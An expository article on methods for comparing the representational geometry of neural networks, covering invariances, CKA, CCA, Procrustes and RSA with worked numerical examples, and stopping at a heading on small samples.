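# Comparing the representational geometry of neural networks across models and training time

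## What is compared when two representations are compared

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. A layer responds to each input with a list of numbers, one per unit, and the layer's *representation* is the collection of these lists for a set of inputs. Two networks can reach the same accuracy with quite different representations, and a single network's representation changes as it learns. Comparing representational geometry means measuring how similar two such collections are in layout: which inputs lie close together or far apart, and how the whole collection bends and stretches. Machine-learning researchers use these comparisons to study training and architecture, and neuroscientists use them to compare networks with brain recordings.

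### A network with three hidden units

*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) starts with a simple example, a network with three hidden units. Its input is an angle θ, given as the two coordinates of a point on a circle, cos θ and sin θ. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two coordinates and applies the function tanh, which squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The network should output 1 for angles between 0 and 180 degrees and −1 for the others.

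Suppose we feed this network 360 angles, one per degree, and record the hidden layer's activations in a table. This table is the *activation matrix*, with 360 rows, one per input, and 3 columns, one per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two activation matrices, R and R′, and returns one number. The matrices can have different numbers of columns, though some measures don't allow this. Their rows must match, so that row 90 in both is the response to the same angle.

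Each row is also a point in the *state space*, which has one axis per unit. Neighbouring angles produce neighbouring responses, so the 360 points trace a closed loop through three dimensions. The loop is one-dimensional because the angle alone determines where a point lies on it. The circle of inputs that produces the loop is the *input manifold*, a smooth set of inputs that a few coordinates can describe. This circle needs only one coordinate, even though the network receives two numbers.

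The *Jacobian* records how the layer's activity changes when the input coordinates change slightly. If unit i has weights aᵢ and bᵢ, its response is

zᵢ = tanh(aᵢ cos θ + bᵢ sin θ),

and the derivative of that response with respect to the angle is

dzᵢ/dθ = (1 − zᵢ²)(bᵢ cos θ − aᵢ sin θ).

The three derivatives, stacked, form the Jacobian at θ, which has one column per input coordinate and so a single column here. The length of this column is the speed at which the point moves along the loop as the angle changes. Pellegrino and Chadwick found that in the trained network this speed was high near the two class boundaries, so a small change in the angle there moves the representation a long way. They did not find this effect in the untrained network.

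A network's weights have random values before training. The *seed* is the number that determines those values and, often, the order of the training data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Training from two seeds produces two loops, and a series of checkpoints from either run shows how its loop changes shape.

### Why the columns do not line up

Comparing two activation matrices column by column, unit 1 against unit 1 and unit 2 against unit 2, fails because the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping units 1 and 2 of the small network, along with their outgoing weights, swaps two columns of the activation matrix but leaves every output unchanged. The order a training run produces depends on the random seed.

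Reordering units is the simplest change that leaves a network's outputs the same, but there are others. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass positive sums on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) point out in *Not all solutions are created equal* that one can multiply such a unit's incoming weights by any positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. This multiplies the unit's column by that factor without changing the network's outputs.

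Even on toy problems, two networks that learn the same task can differ when compared unit by unit. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two small networks that both learned an ellipse-shaped boundary with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit defines a straight line across the input plane, and the lines of same-numbered units in the two networks differ in both position and orientation.

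*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether reordering the units of one network could match them to those of another. It compared four image classifiers that shared an architecture and differed only in their random initial weights. Their accuracies on ImageNet were almost identical, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the researchers found the most correlated unit in the same layer of another, using the whole validation set. The best correlation was close to 1 for some units but near 0.3 for others, which therefore had no real counterpart. Requiring one-to-one pairs often made the worst matches much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a family of features, such as human faces, that the other represents with five, which leaves the sixth unit without a partner. If so, what two networks share is represented by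 groups of units, or by directions in state space that don't correspond to any single unit, and a comparison has to work at that level.

### Choosing which changes to ignore

Every measure therefore needs a rule about which differences do not count. An *invariance* is such a rule: a measure is invariant to a class of changes if its score stays put when either activation matrix undergoes one of them. Klabunde and colleagues list the classes in common use:

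- reordering the units;
- rotating or reflecting the state space, which includes reordering as a special case;
- multiplying every response by the same positive number;
- adding the same constant vector to every response;
- applying any invertible linear transformation, which may stretch some directions more than others;
- applying an invertible linear transformation and then a constant shift.

Rotating the three-unit network's loop preserves all distances between its points. A general linear transformation can flatten the loop almost into a line, and a measure with the last two invariances would not detect the change.

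Researchers disagree about how much a comparison should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring all invertible linear transformations, because the next linear layer could undo any of them without changing what the network does. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is sensitive to such transformations. They also noted that when a layer has more units than inputs, a measure that ignores all of these transformations treats all representations of full rank (those in which no input's response is a linear combination of the others) as equivalent. A measure that is too strict, however, will register a difference between a network and a copy of itself with its units reordered. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) observes that different measures often give conflicting pictures of the same systems. Some of these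 conflicts probably arise only because the measures ignore different things.

Unlike hidden units, outputs can be matched by position across networks, because the first output of a digit classifier stands for the same digit in every network. A measure that ignored the order of outputs could give a perfect score to two classifiers that never agreed on a label.

### Same outputs, different arrangement

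*Representational similarity* means that two networks arrange their internal responses alike, and *functional similarity* means that they produce the same outputs. Braun and colleagues show that inferring one from the other is unsafe, using a network simple enough for exact algebra. It is a two-layer linear network with hidden response h = W₁x and output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output W₂W₁x unchanged but changes the hidden responses to Qh. Distances between inputs in the hidden layer can then be very different.

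In a task where the network must place items in a hierarchy, they choose weights that solve the task optimally and produce hidden responses that form the shape of an elephant when plotted. They then take a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, and use an optimisation procedure to reshape its responses to 1,024 training images until the responses together resemble a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stays the same.

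The opposite case takes less work. Leave W₁ alone and change W₂, and the hidden representation is identical while the outputs differ.

Ordinary training is unlikely to give a network an arbitrary representational geometry, and Braun and colleagues partly explain why. They compute the expected error when random noise disturbs the weights. The solutions most robust to this noise minimize the combined size of the hidden responses and readout weights. In these solutions, the training data determine a unique table of similarities between inputs, regardless of the random seed. Requiring robustness to input noise or low error on new data does not make the table unique. Two trained networks may therefore have similar representations because both training runs favor small, robust weights, as well as because they share a task. The proofs cover two-layer linear networks, and simulations of ReLU networks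 show similar results. The analysis does not establish which solution a given training procedure reaches.

Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference in outputs.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, find that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues' result because the definitions differ. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar if neither holds any information about the input that the other lacks, and functionally similar with respect to a task if the same is true of information about the correct answer. Since the answer is a function of the input, the first kind of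 similarity guarantees the second. Their functional similarity concerns what an ideal readout could extract from the layer, whereas Braun and colleagues ask what the network's own readout produces. Two networks with the same hidden layer but different W₂ are therefore functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense but not in Braun and colleagues'. The information-based definition also allows large differences in geometry, because multiplying a layer by an invertible Q destroys no information. Almudévar and Ortega tighten it by limiting how powerful the readout may be, and two representations can then differ for a linear readout but be equivalent for a more flexible one.

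### A flat sheet and a rolled one

After deciding which rotations and rescalings to ignore, we still have to decide which distances to measure. When a sheet of paper with two dots on it is rolled up, the straight line between the dots, through the air, gets shorter. The path between them along the paper stays the same length, as does every other path drawn on the sheet, and the angles between these paths don't change either.

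The *extrinsic geometry* of a representation is how its points lie in state space, including how the surface they form is bent. Its *intrinsic geometry* is the lengths and angles measured along that surface. Rolling a sheet changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, use this example to show that an extrinsic measure can give a large difference between two representations whose intrinsic geometry is identical. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a flat rubber sheet is stretched and squeezed in very fine alternating bands while staying flat. No point moves far, so the sheet looks almost unchanged from outside, but lengths along it change drastically from place to place. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that the gap between extrinsic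 and intrinsic differences can be made arbitrarily large in both directions.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also argue that intrinsic geometry is more informative about what a network computes. This is plausible for questions such as which input differences a layer exaggerates or suppresses. It is less clear for questions about the output, because a linear readout depends on positions in state space, which differ between a rolled sheet and a flat one. They list the relation between intrinsic geometry and downstream outputs as an open problem.

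### Where the methods come from

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the oldest of the widely used methods, comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini presented it in 2008, though the review *Representational maps in the brain* traces its roots to earlier work in psychology and on recordings from single neurons. RSA describes a representation by a table of distances between the responses to each pair of stimuli. Because the table doesn't refer to individual neurons, Kriegeskorte and his coworkers could compare human brain scans with recordings from single cells in monkeys. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) adds comparisons of brains with computational models and with behaviour.

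In machine learning, Li and colleagues asked in 2015 whether networks trained from different seeds converge on the same representations. SVCCA (2017) reduces each layer to its main directions of variation, then finds linear combinations of units that correlate across networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA, 2019) tabulates the similarities between inputs within each network, then measures how much the two networks' tables overlap. These methods treat a representation as a static cloud of points, but two later methods compare other properties. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA, 2023) compares how activity evolves in time, and metric similarity analysis (MSA), which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino introduced in 2026, compares how networks stretch the input manifold.

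### Four comparisons

| What differs | What stays the same | What the comparison asks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Architecture, task, training procedure | How much of the representation is down to chance? |
| Architecture | Task and inputs | Does the task lead different designs to the same arrangement? |
| Trained or untrained | Architecture and inputs | What does training add to what random weights already do with these inputs? |
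| Checkpoint | The training run | When does the arrangement form, and does it keep changing once accuracy has levelled off? |

It makes sense to start by comparing networks that differ only in their random seed, even when the interest lies elsewhere, because a difference between two architectures means little if two runs of the same architecture differ as much. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared convolutional layers of identically built networks trained from different initialisations. They measured how far groups of units in one network span the same subspace as groups in the other, and found the layers less similar than commonly expected.

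Checkpoints from the same training run are a special case because each unit keeps its index, so their columns correspond and can be compared one by one. But the columns can change without changing what the network does. Braun and colleagues moved a linear network at random among weight settings that all compute the same function, and a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon stopped working.

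## Measures that compare clouds of activation vectors

Because the order of units is arbitrary, a measure must either find a correspondence between the two networks' units or compare the networks without one. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) divide most existing measures this way. Linear regression, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and Procrustes distance fit a mapping between the two sets of units. RSA and CKA instead compare the networks' tables of distances or similarities between inputs.

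We can illustrate each measure with two networks, A and B, which each have two units and receive the same four inputs. A's responses lie at the corners of a square, and B's lie at the corners of a rectangle.

| Input | Response in A | Response in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |

The only difference is that B's first unit responds twice as strongly. Let A and B also stand for the two activation matrices. Their columns already average to zero. With real data the first step is usually to subtract each column's mean (*centring*), which makes a measure ignore constant shifts. The size of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so ‖A‖² = 8 and ‖B‖² = 20. Most of the measures also need the dot products between units:

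AᵀA = diag(4, 4), BᵀB = diag(16, 4), AᵀB = diag(8, 4),

where diag(8, 4) is a table with 8 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### Pairing the units

The strictest measures ignore little more than the order of the units. The one-to-one matching distance is the smallest value of ‖A − BP‖ over all reorderings P of B's columns. Finding the best reordering is a standard assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of units (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*). Trying every reordering would be infeasible for a layer of realistic width. In the example, the existing order is best and the distance is 2. To remove the effect of overall size, we can take the cosine between the matched matrices, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their norms: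 (8 + 4)/(√8 · √20) = 12/√160 = 0.949.

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal width. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) removes this restriction by letting a unit be matched partly to several units. Each unit in a layer of N units carries a mass of 1/N, and a plan specifies how much of that mass goes to each unit of the other layer. A plan's score is the sum, over all pairs of units, of the mass moved times the squared distance between their columns. The soft matching distance is the square root of the lowest score. For layers of equal width, a one-to-one pairing achieves the lowest score, and the soft matching distance equals the one-to-one matching distance up to a factor of √N.

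Khosla and Williams also define a soft matching correlation, which scales every column to length one and finds the plan with the highest average correlation. It equals 1 for the square and the rectangle because scaling the columns removes their only difference.

Suppose a third network has five units, four of them copies of A's first unit and one a copy of A's second. Each of A's units carries 0.5 of the mass, but the single copy of the second unit can take only 0.2 of it. The remaining 0.3 must go to copies of the first unit, which have zero correlation with the second, so the score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Li and colleagues used several matching procedures, including a looser one that pairs each unit with its most correlated partner and lets several units share a partner. This procedure would give a score of 1 when matching A's units to the five. Khosla and Williams object that such a score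 makes a wide layer look similar to almost anything. Two networks with nothing in common can both match perfectly to a third that contains the units of both.

Pairing makes sense when the individual axes of state space have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, built so that each axis runs between two opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Whether individual units in trained networks have this kind of meaning has to be tested. Khosla and Williams report that units in biological networks and in deep layers of artificial networks match across networks better than chance.

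### Rotating one cloud onto the other

Procrustes distance replaces the reordering P with any rotation or reflection Q, and looks for the smallest ‖A − BQ‖. There is an exact solution in three steps:

1. Compute AᵀB.
2. Factor it as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and S is a diagonal table of non-negative numbers, the *singular values*.
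3. Set Q = VUᵀ.

With this Q, the overlap between A and BQ equals the sum of the singular values. In the example they are 8 and 4, so

distance² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 · 12 = 8 + 20 − 24 = 4,

and the distance is 2. The version that ignores overall size is again a cosine, 12/√160 = 0.949.

This equals the score from one-to-one matching only because the rectangle's sides are already parallel to the square's. If the rectangle is rotated by 45 degrees, the Procrustes cosine stays at 0.949, while the score for the best pairing of units falls to 0.671. The singular-value formula also works for layers of different widths, so Khosla and Williams recommend it over padding the narrower matrix with zeros.

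Papers use the name "Procrustes" for several different scores. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials*, which compares models of forces between atoms, reports one minus the ratio of the squared mismatch to the sum of the two clouds' squared sizes. For the square and the rectangle, this gives 1 − 4/28 = 0.857. Multiplying all of B's responses by ten, without rescaling the matrices first, lowers the score to 0.12, though the shape hasn't changed. A Procrustes score therefore needs to be reported with its formula and preprocessing.

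### Comparing tables of similarities

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks. Linear CKA starts with the dot product of the responses to each pair of inputs. For network A, these form the table AAᵀ. Its first row is (2, 0, 0, −2), so the response to input 1 is perpendicular to the responses to inputs 2 and 3 and opposite to the response to input 4. The first row of BBᵀ is (5, 3, −3, −5). In B, the responses to inputs 1 and 2 are similar because they differ only along the short side of the rectangle.

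CKA is the cosine between the two tables. Multiply matching entries and add them up, then divide by the sizes of both tables. Each row contributes 20 to the sum, so

CKA = 80 / (√32 · √272) = 0.857.

The sum over pairs of inputs equals a sum over pairs of units, which gives a formula that is cheaper when there are more inputs than units:

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖) = (8² + 4²) / (√32 · √272).

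Like the Procrustes cosine, linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and overall size, but it weights the directions of a cloud differently. Kornblith and colleagues show that its numerator compares every main direction of one cloud with every main direction of the other and weights each comparison by the variance along both, so directions with little variance hardly count. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found that the shared directions were mainly those with large variance. The last layer before the output had about ten of these, the same as the number of classes.

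Variance can reflect how many units carry a signal as well as how strongly each one responds. The five-unit network with four copies of A's first unit has the same table of dot products as network B, so its CKA with A is also 0.857, although it contains nothing that A lacks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues more generally that rescaling and duplicating units changes the weights of shared directions, so raw linear CKA can stay below 1 for networks that agree in every other respect. Procrustes is also sensitive to rescaling and duplication, because the overlap it computes depends only on the two tables of dot products. Whether this is a fault depends on whether a signal carried by many units should count for more.

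Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity between responses. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two responses and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If K and L are the two networks' kernel tables and H is the matrix that subtracts means, then

CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)),

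where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance in each network, because a fixed σ would make the score depend on overall size. A small σ gives more weight to short distances. With σ at 0.8 of the median, the square and the rectangle score 0.855, close to linear CKA, and at 0.4 they score 0.908. Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between the linear and RBF versions in most of their experiments.

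### RSA and when it equals CKA

*ReSi* (2024) defines RSA by an inner function, which compares two responses within a network, and an outer function, which compares the resulting tables, using each pair of inputs once. One common version uses Euclidean distance as the inner function and Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, as the outer function. The four inputs form six pairs, and tied distances each get the average of their ranks.

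| Pairs of inputs | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 2.83 | 5.5 | 4.47 | 5.5 |

The average rank is 3.5. The deviations from it are −1, −1 and 2 in A, and −2, 0 and 2 in B, each occurring twice. The products of the paired deviations sum to 12, and the squared deviations sum to 12 in A and 16 in B, so the correlation is 12/√(12 · 16) = 0.866.

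Because this version uses only the ranks of the distances, it is invariant to any change that preserves their order. The choice of distance also affects the invariances. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of how people perceive scenes, uses one minus the Pearson correlation between two responses. Computing this correlation involves subtracting each response's mean across units. Rotating state space can change these means, so this form of RSA isn't invariant to rotation.

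RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centring step. A later version, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025), gives the exact statement. If RSA uses squared Euclidean distances, centres each distance table by subtracting the row and column means and adding back the overall mean, and then compares the tables by their cosine, the result is linear CKA.

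The first row of squared distances in A is (0, 4, 4, 8). All row and column means are 4, so centring turns the row into (−4, 0, 0, 4), which is −2 times the first row of AAᵀ. In B, the first row (0, 4, 16, 20) becomes (−10, −6, 6, 10), which is −2 times the first row of BBᵀ. The same holds for every other row, and the factor of −2 cancels in the cosine because both tables share it. Centred RSA therefore gives 0.857, the cosine between AAᵀ and BBᵀ. Without centring, the cosine between the tables of squared distances is 0.945.

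The difference arises because distances are never negative, so two uncentred tables overlap even when the representations have nothing in common. If one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 along a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2, linear CKA is 0, but uncentred RSA, computed as the cosine similarity between the squared distances, is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower value. He leaves open whether centring is always desirable. The equivalence doesn't extend to Spearman's correlation, so the 0.866 above remains a different quantity from CKA. A similar result holds for kernel CKA, using distances that level off once points are far apart.

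The choice of measure may matter less on real data than the example suggests. When the scene-perception study replaced Pearson correlation with Spearman, the new alignment scores correlated with the originals at 0.99 across brain regions. The CKA scores correlated with the originals at 0.91, but they were higher in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a later visual region, and lower in early visual areas.

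### Regression and canonical correlations

The remaining measures allow the fitted mapping to stretch some directions more than others. Linear regression predicts each unit of one network from a weighted sum of the other's units, and the score R² is the share of variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − min ‖A − BW‖² / ‖A‖²,

where the minimum is over all weight matrices W. Halving B's first unit reproduces A exactly, so R² = 1. It is also 1 in the other direction, but in general the two directions differ. R² ignores any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network, and only rotations, reflections and overall size in the network it predicts.

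CCA treats the networks symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These correlations are the *canonical correlations*, and the usual score is their mean. They are computed by *whitening* each cloud, which means rescaling it to have equal variance in all directions, and then taking the singular values of the matrix of dot products between A's whitened units and B's. Whitening divides both of A's columns by 2, and B's columns by 4 and 2. The two matrices are then identical, with entries of ½ and −½, so both canonical correlations and their mean are 1.

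The variants of CCA differ in how much weight they give each canonical correlation. This example can't show the difference because both correlations are 1. In another network, C, the responses form A's square with inputs 3 and 4 swapped. C's first unit behaves like A's first unit, but its second is uncorrelated with both of A's units. The canonical correlations between B and C are 1 and 0.

- **CCA** takes the plain mean, 0.5.
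- **SVCCA** keeps just enough of each cloud's main directions to explain a chosen share of the variance. With a threshold of 99% it keeps both of B's directions and scores 0.5. With a threshold of 75% it keeps only B's long direction, which holds 80% of the variance, and scores 1.
- **Projection-weighted CCA** (PWCCA) weights each correlation by how much the corresponding direction contributes to one network's activity. With B's weights, 4 and 2, the score is 4/6 = 0.667. With C's equal weights it is 0.5.
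- **Linear regression** amounts to the same kind of weighted mean with squared correlations and squared contributions. C predicts 16/20 = 0.8 of B's variance, and B predicts half of C's.

SVCCA is invariant to a linear transformation only if the transformation leaves the retained directions unchanged. PWCCA isn't even invariant to rotations of the activations of the network that supplies the weights, because its weights are sums of absolute values, whereas regression uses sums of squares.

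Kornblith and colleagues raised a more serious problem with CCA. When a layer is wide enough, a linear transformation can turn any full-rank representation into any other. After centring, four points span at most three dimensions, so three units are enough to cause the problem here. If A and B each had a third unit that made their four points span all three dimensions, CCA would give 1 however we shuffled the inputs in one of them. A convolutional layer can easily have more units than the test set has images. CCA is also sensitive to small disturbances when some directions have very little variance, which is why SVCCA drops those directions. Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether measures could find the corresponding layer in an identically built convolutional network trained from another seed. Linear CKA succeeded, while the CCA variants mostly failed.

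### Why the answers differ

The square A and the rectangle B have the same main directions, so CCA, Procrustes and linear CKA each reduce to a cosine between two short lists of numbers. The singular values, which measure the spread of each cloud along its main directions, are 2 and 2 for A and 4 and 2 for B.

- CCA sets every spread to one: (1, 1) against (1, 1), cosine 1.
- Procrustes uses the spreads themselves: (2, 2) against (4, 2), cosine 0.949.
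- Linear CKA uses their squares: (4, 4) against (16, 4), cosine 0.857.

CKA thus penalises the stretched side more than Procrustes does, and CCA doesn't penalise it at all. Rank-based RSA doesn't fit this pattern, as other rectangles show. In the next table, network B has its corners at (±s, ±1).

| Stretch s | CCA | Procrustes cosine | RSA (Spearman) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.996 |
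| 2 | 1 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 0.857 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.774 | 0.866 | 0.714 |

Even a slight stretch breaks the tie between the square's sides, and RSA drops from 1 to 0.866. Further stretching doesn't change the order of the distances, so the score stays at 0.866. Real data rarely contain exact ties, but designed stimuli can produce nearly equal distances, and noise may then determine their ranks.

Scores from different measures are not on a common scale. The same pair of networks can have a Procrustes cosine of 0.949 and a CKA of 0.857, so a higher score on one measure than on another does not indicate greater similarity.

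### From a score to a distance

For ranking a few pairs of networks, any of these scores may do. Analyses of many networks often need a true distance, or *metric*, which satisfies three conditions:

- It is zero exactly when two representations are equivalent under the chosen invariances.
- It is the same in both directions.
- Going from one network to another directly is never longer than going by way of a third (the *triangle inequality*).

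Regression fails the second condition, symmetry. CKA is symmetric, but the obvious way to turn it into a distance, 1 − CKA, fails the third condition, the triangle inequality. Suppose network D has its corners at (±1, ±2), so that it stretches the second unit where B stretches the first. The square A lies halfway between them. The distance 1 − CKA is 0.143 from B to A and 0.143 from A to D, which add up to 0.285 before rounding. The direct distance from B to D is 0.529, which is longer than the route through A.

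Taking the arccosine of CKA gives a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially the angle between two Gram matrices (tables of dot products), though strictly it is the cosine of that angle. If we scale every Gram matrix to size one, the matrices are points on a sphere, and the angle between two of them is the length of the shortest path along its surface, which is why the angles obey the inequality. For example, the angle is 31.0 degrees from B to A and from A to D, and 61.9 degrees from B to D, which equals the sum of the other two before rounding. One minus the cosine violates the inequality because it grows roughly with the square of a small angle, so two short steps add up to less than the direct distance.

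Williams and colleagues build a family of metrics, *generalised shape metrics*, from a similar idea. They apply some fixed preprocessing, such as centring, to each activation matrix and choose a set of permitted transformations. The distance between two matrices is then the smallest mismatch, or the smallest angle, that can be reached by applying a permitted transformation to one of them. The result is a metric if the transformations preserve distances and form a *group*, meaning that the set includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and any two members applied in succession.

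The proof of the triangle inequality uses both conditions. Suppose one transformation best aligns network Z with X, and another best aligns Y with Z. Applying the second and then the first is a permitted way to align Y with X, so the best alignment of Y with X is at least as good. The distance left by this combined alignment is at most the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y, because applying the first transformation to both Z and the aligned Y preserves the distance between them.

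Reorderings of units form such a group, which gives the one-to-one matching distance. Rotations with reflections form another, which gives Procrustes distance and its angular version. General linear transformations don't preserve distances, but whitening both clouds first and then rotating gives the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, which is a metric. Partial whitening lies in between:

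X̃ = X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)),

for a centred activation matrix X, with I the identity matrix and α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this gives CCA and at α = 1 Procrustes. For the square and the rectangle, α = 0.5 gives a cosine of 0.970. Williams and colleagues note that real data usually require some α above 0, because the covariance matrix XᵀX is often close to having no inverse.

Violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice. Williams and colleagues analysed recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain and 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a database of network architectures. With one minus the Procrustes cosine as the distance, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions were further apart than the sum of their distances to some third region. About 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of classifiers, compared at their first layer, violated the inequality in the same way. RSA with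 Spearman's correlation had violations in 14 of the pairs of regions. The brain regions also clustered differently under the uncorrected score than under the metric.

### Clusters and maps of many networks

Clustering algorithms rely on the triangle inequality, because two networks that are each close to a third should be close enough to each other to share a cluster. A metric also makes it reasonable to look for a map that represents networks as points, with distances that approximate those between their representations. Williams and colleagues found that about 20 dimensions were enough to keep the error in these distances to at most about 5% for 95% of pairs of brain regions, and about 10% for 95% of pairs of classifiers. Related brain regions lay near one another. The classifiers' coordinates predicted their test accuracy moderately well, even when computed from the first layer, which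 has the same architecture in all of these networks.

Two-dimensional maps distorted the distances badly. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used such maps to compare recurrent networks, which carry a state forward in time. The networks grouped by architecture under both SVCCA and CKA, and the paper also shows the full tables of distances. Apparent clusters on a map need to be checked against such tables, since neighbours on the map may be far apart in the original distances.

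### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure depends on which differences matter to the question. One way to choose is to imagine a later stage that reads the layer through weighted sums. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many possible tasks. If readout weights can be as large as needed, a readout can undo any stretch, so it is reasonable to ignore stretches, as CCA does. If large weights are penalized, signals in low-variance directions are harder to use, which favors a measure that takes stretching into account.

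The number of inputs also limits the choice of measure. More permissive measures can more easily fit chance agreement, and Williams and colleagues found that they needed more inputs before their values settled. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that CKA is also biased when there are few inputs or recorded units.

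In the table below, all measures work on centred data, and RSA uses Euclidean distances.

| Measure | Square against rectangle | Differences it ignores | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching (cosine) | 0.949 | Order of units, overall size | Do single units have counterparts of the same relative strength? |
| Soft matching correlation | 1 | Order of units, strength of each unit | Do single units have counterparts, even in layers of different width? |
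| Procrustes (cosine) | 0.949 | Rotation, reflection, overall size | Do the clouds have the same shape, with minor directions included? |
| Linear CKA | 0.857 | Rotation, reflection, overall size | Do the directions with most variance agree? |
| RBF CKA | 0.855 (σ = 0.8 of median) | The same, if σ scales with the distances | Do the networks agree on which inputs are close together? |
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.866 | The same, and any change that keeps the order of distances | Do a network and a brain, measured in different units, rank pairs of inputs alike? |
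| Linear regression | 1 | Any invertible linear change to the predictor; rotation, reflection and size in the target | How much of one network's activity can the other predict? |
| PWCCA | 1 | Order of units and overall size in the weighting network; any invertible linear change to the other | Are one network's most active directions present in the other? |
| SVCCA | 1 | Linear changes that leave the retained directions in place | Do the main directions carry the same signals, whatever their relative strength? |
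| CCA | 1 | Any invertible linear change | Is the same information linearly available, given many more inputs than units? |

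## Choosing inputs, sample sizes and null baselines

A similarity score depends on the inputs as well as on the two networks. Two image classifiers that both separate cats from trucks will score high on a mixture of cat and truck images, even if they arrange the cats differently. Only a set containing nothing but cats would show that difference. The inputs should therefore vary in the respect being studied. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared image classifiers with brain scans using one photograph from each of 720 object classes. When two networks take different kinds of input, each input to one network must be paired with an input to the other that has a matching meaning. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision models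 with language models on 1,024 images paired with text.

### Layers, positions and scaling

Networks with the same architecture can be compared layer by layer. For networks of different depth, researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. The full table of scores is more informative, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the similarity.

A convolutional layer applies the same set of filters, its channels, at every position of an image. With 512 channels and a 7 × 7 grid of positions, it produces 25,088 numbers per image. We can turn these into a row of the activation matrix in several ways:

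- Keeping all 25,088 numbers preserves the position of each feature, but two networks that detect the same feature one position apart will then look different.
- Averaging each channel over the grid leaves 512 columns and discards position.
- Giving each position its own row yields 49 rows per image, but these rows are not independent of one another.

The same choice arises with language models, because they produce one list of numbers per token (a word or piece of a word). Gröger and colleagues averaged over tokens for the language models and used the class token, an extra position whose activity summarises the image, for the vision models.

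After the usual centring, dividing each column by its standard deviation gives weakly active units the same weight as strongly active ones. It also makes CKA sensitive to rotation, since the standard deviations depend on the choice of axes.

### Why small samples give high scores

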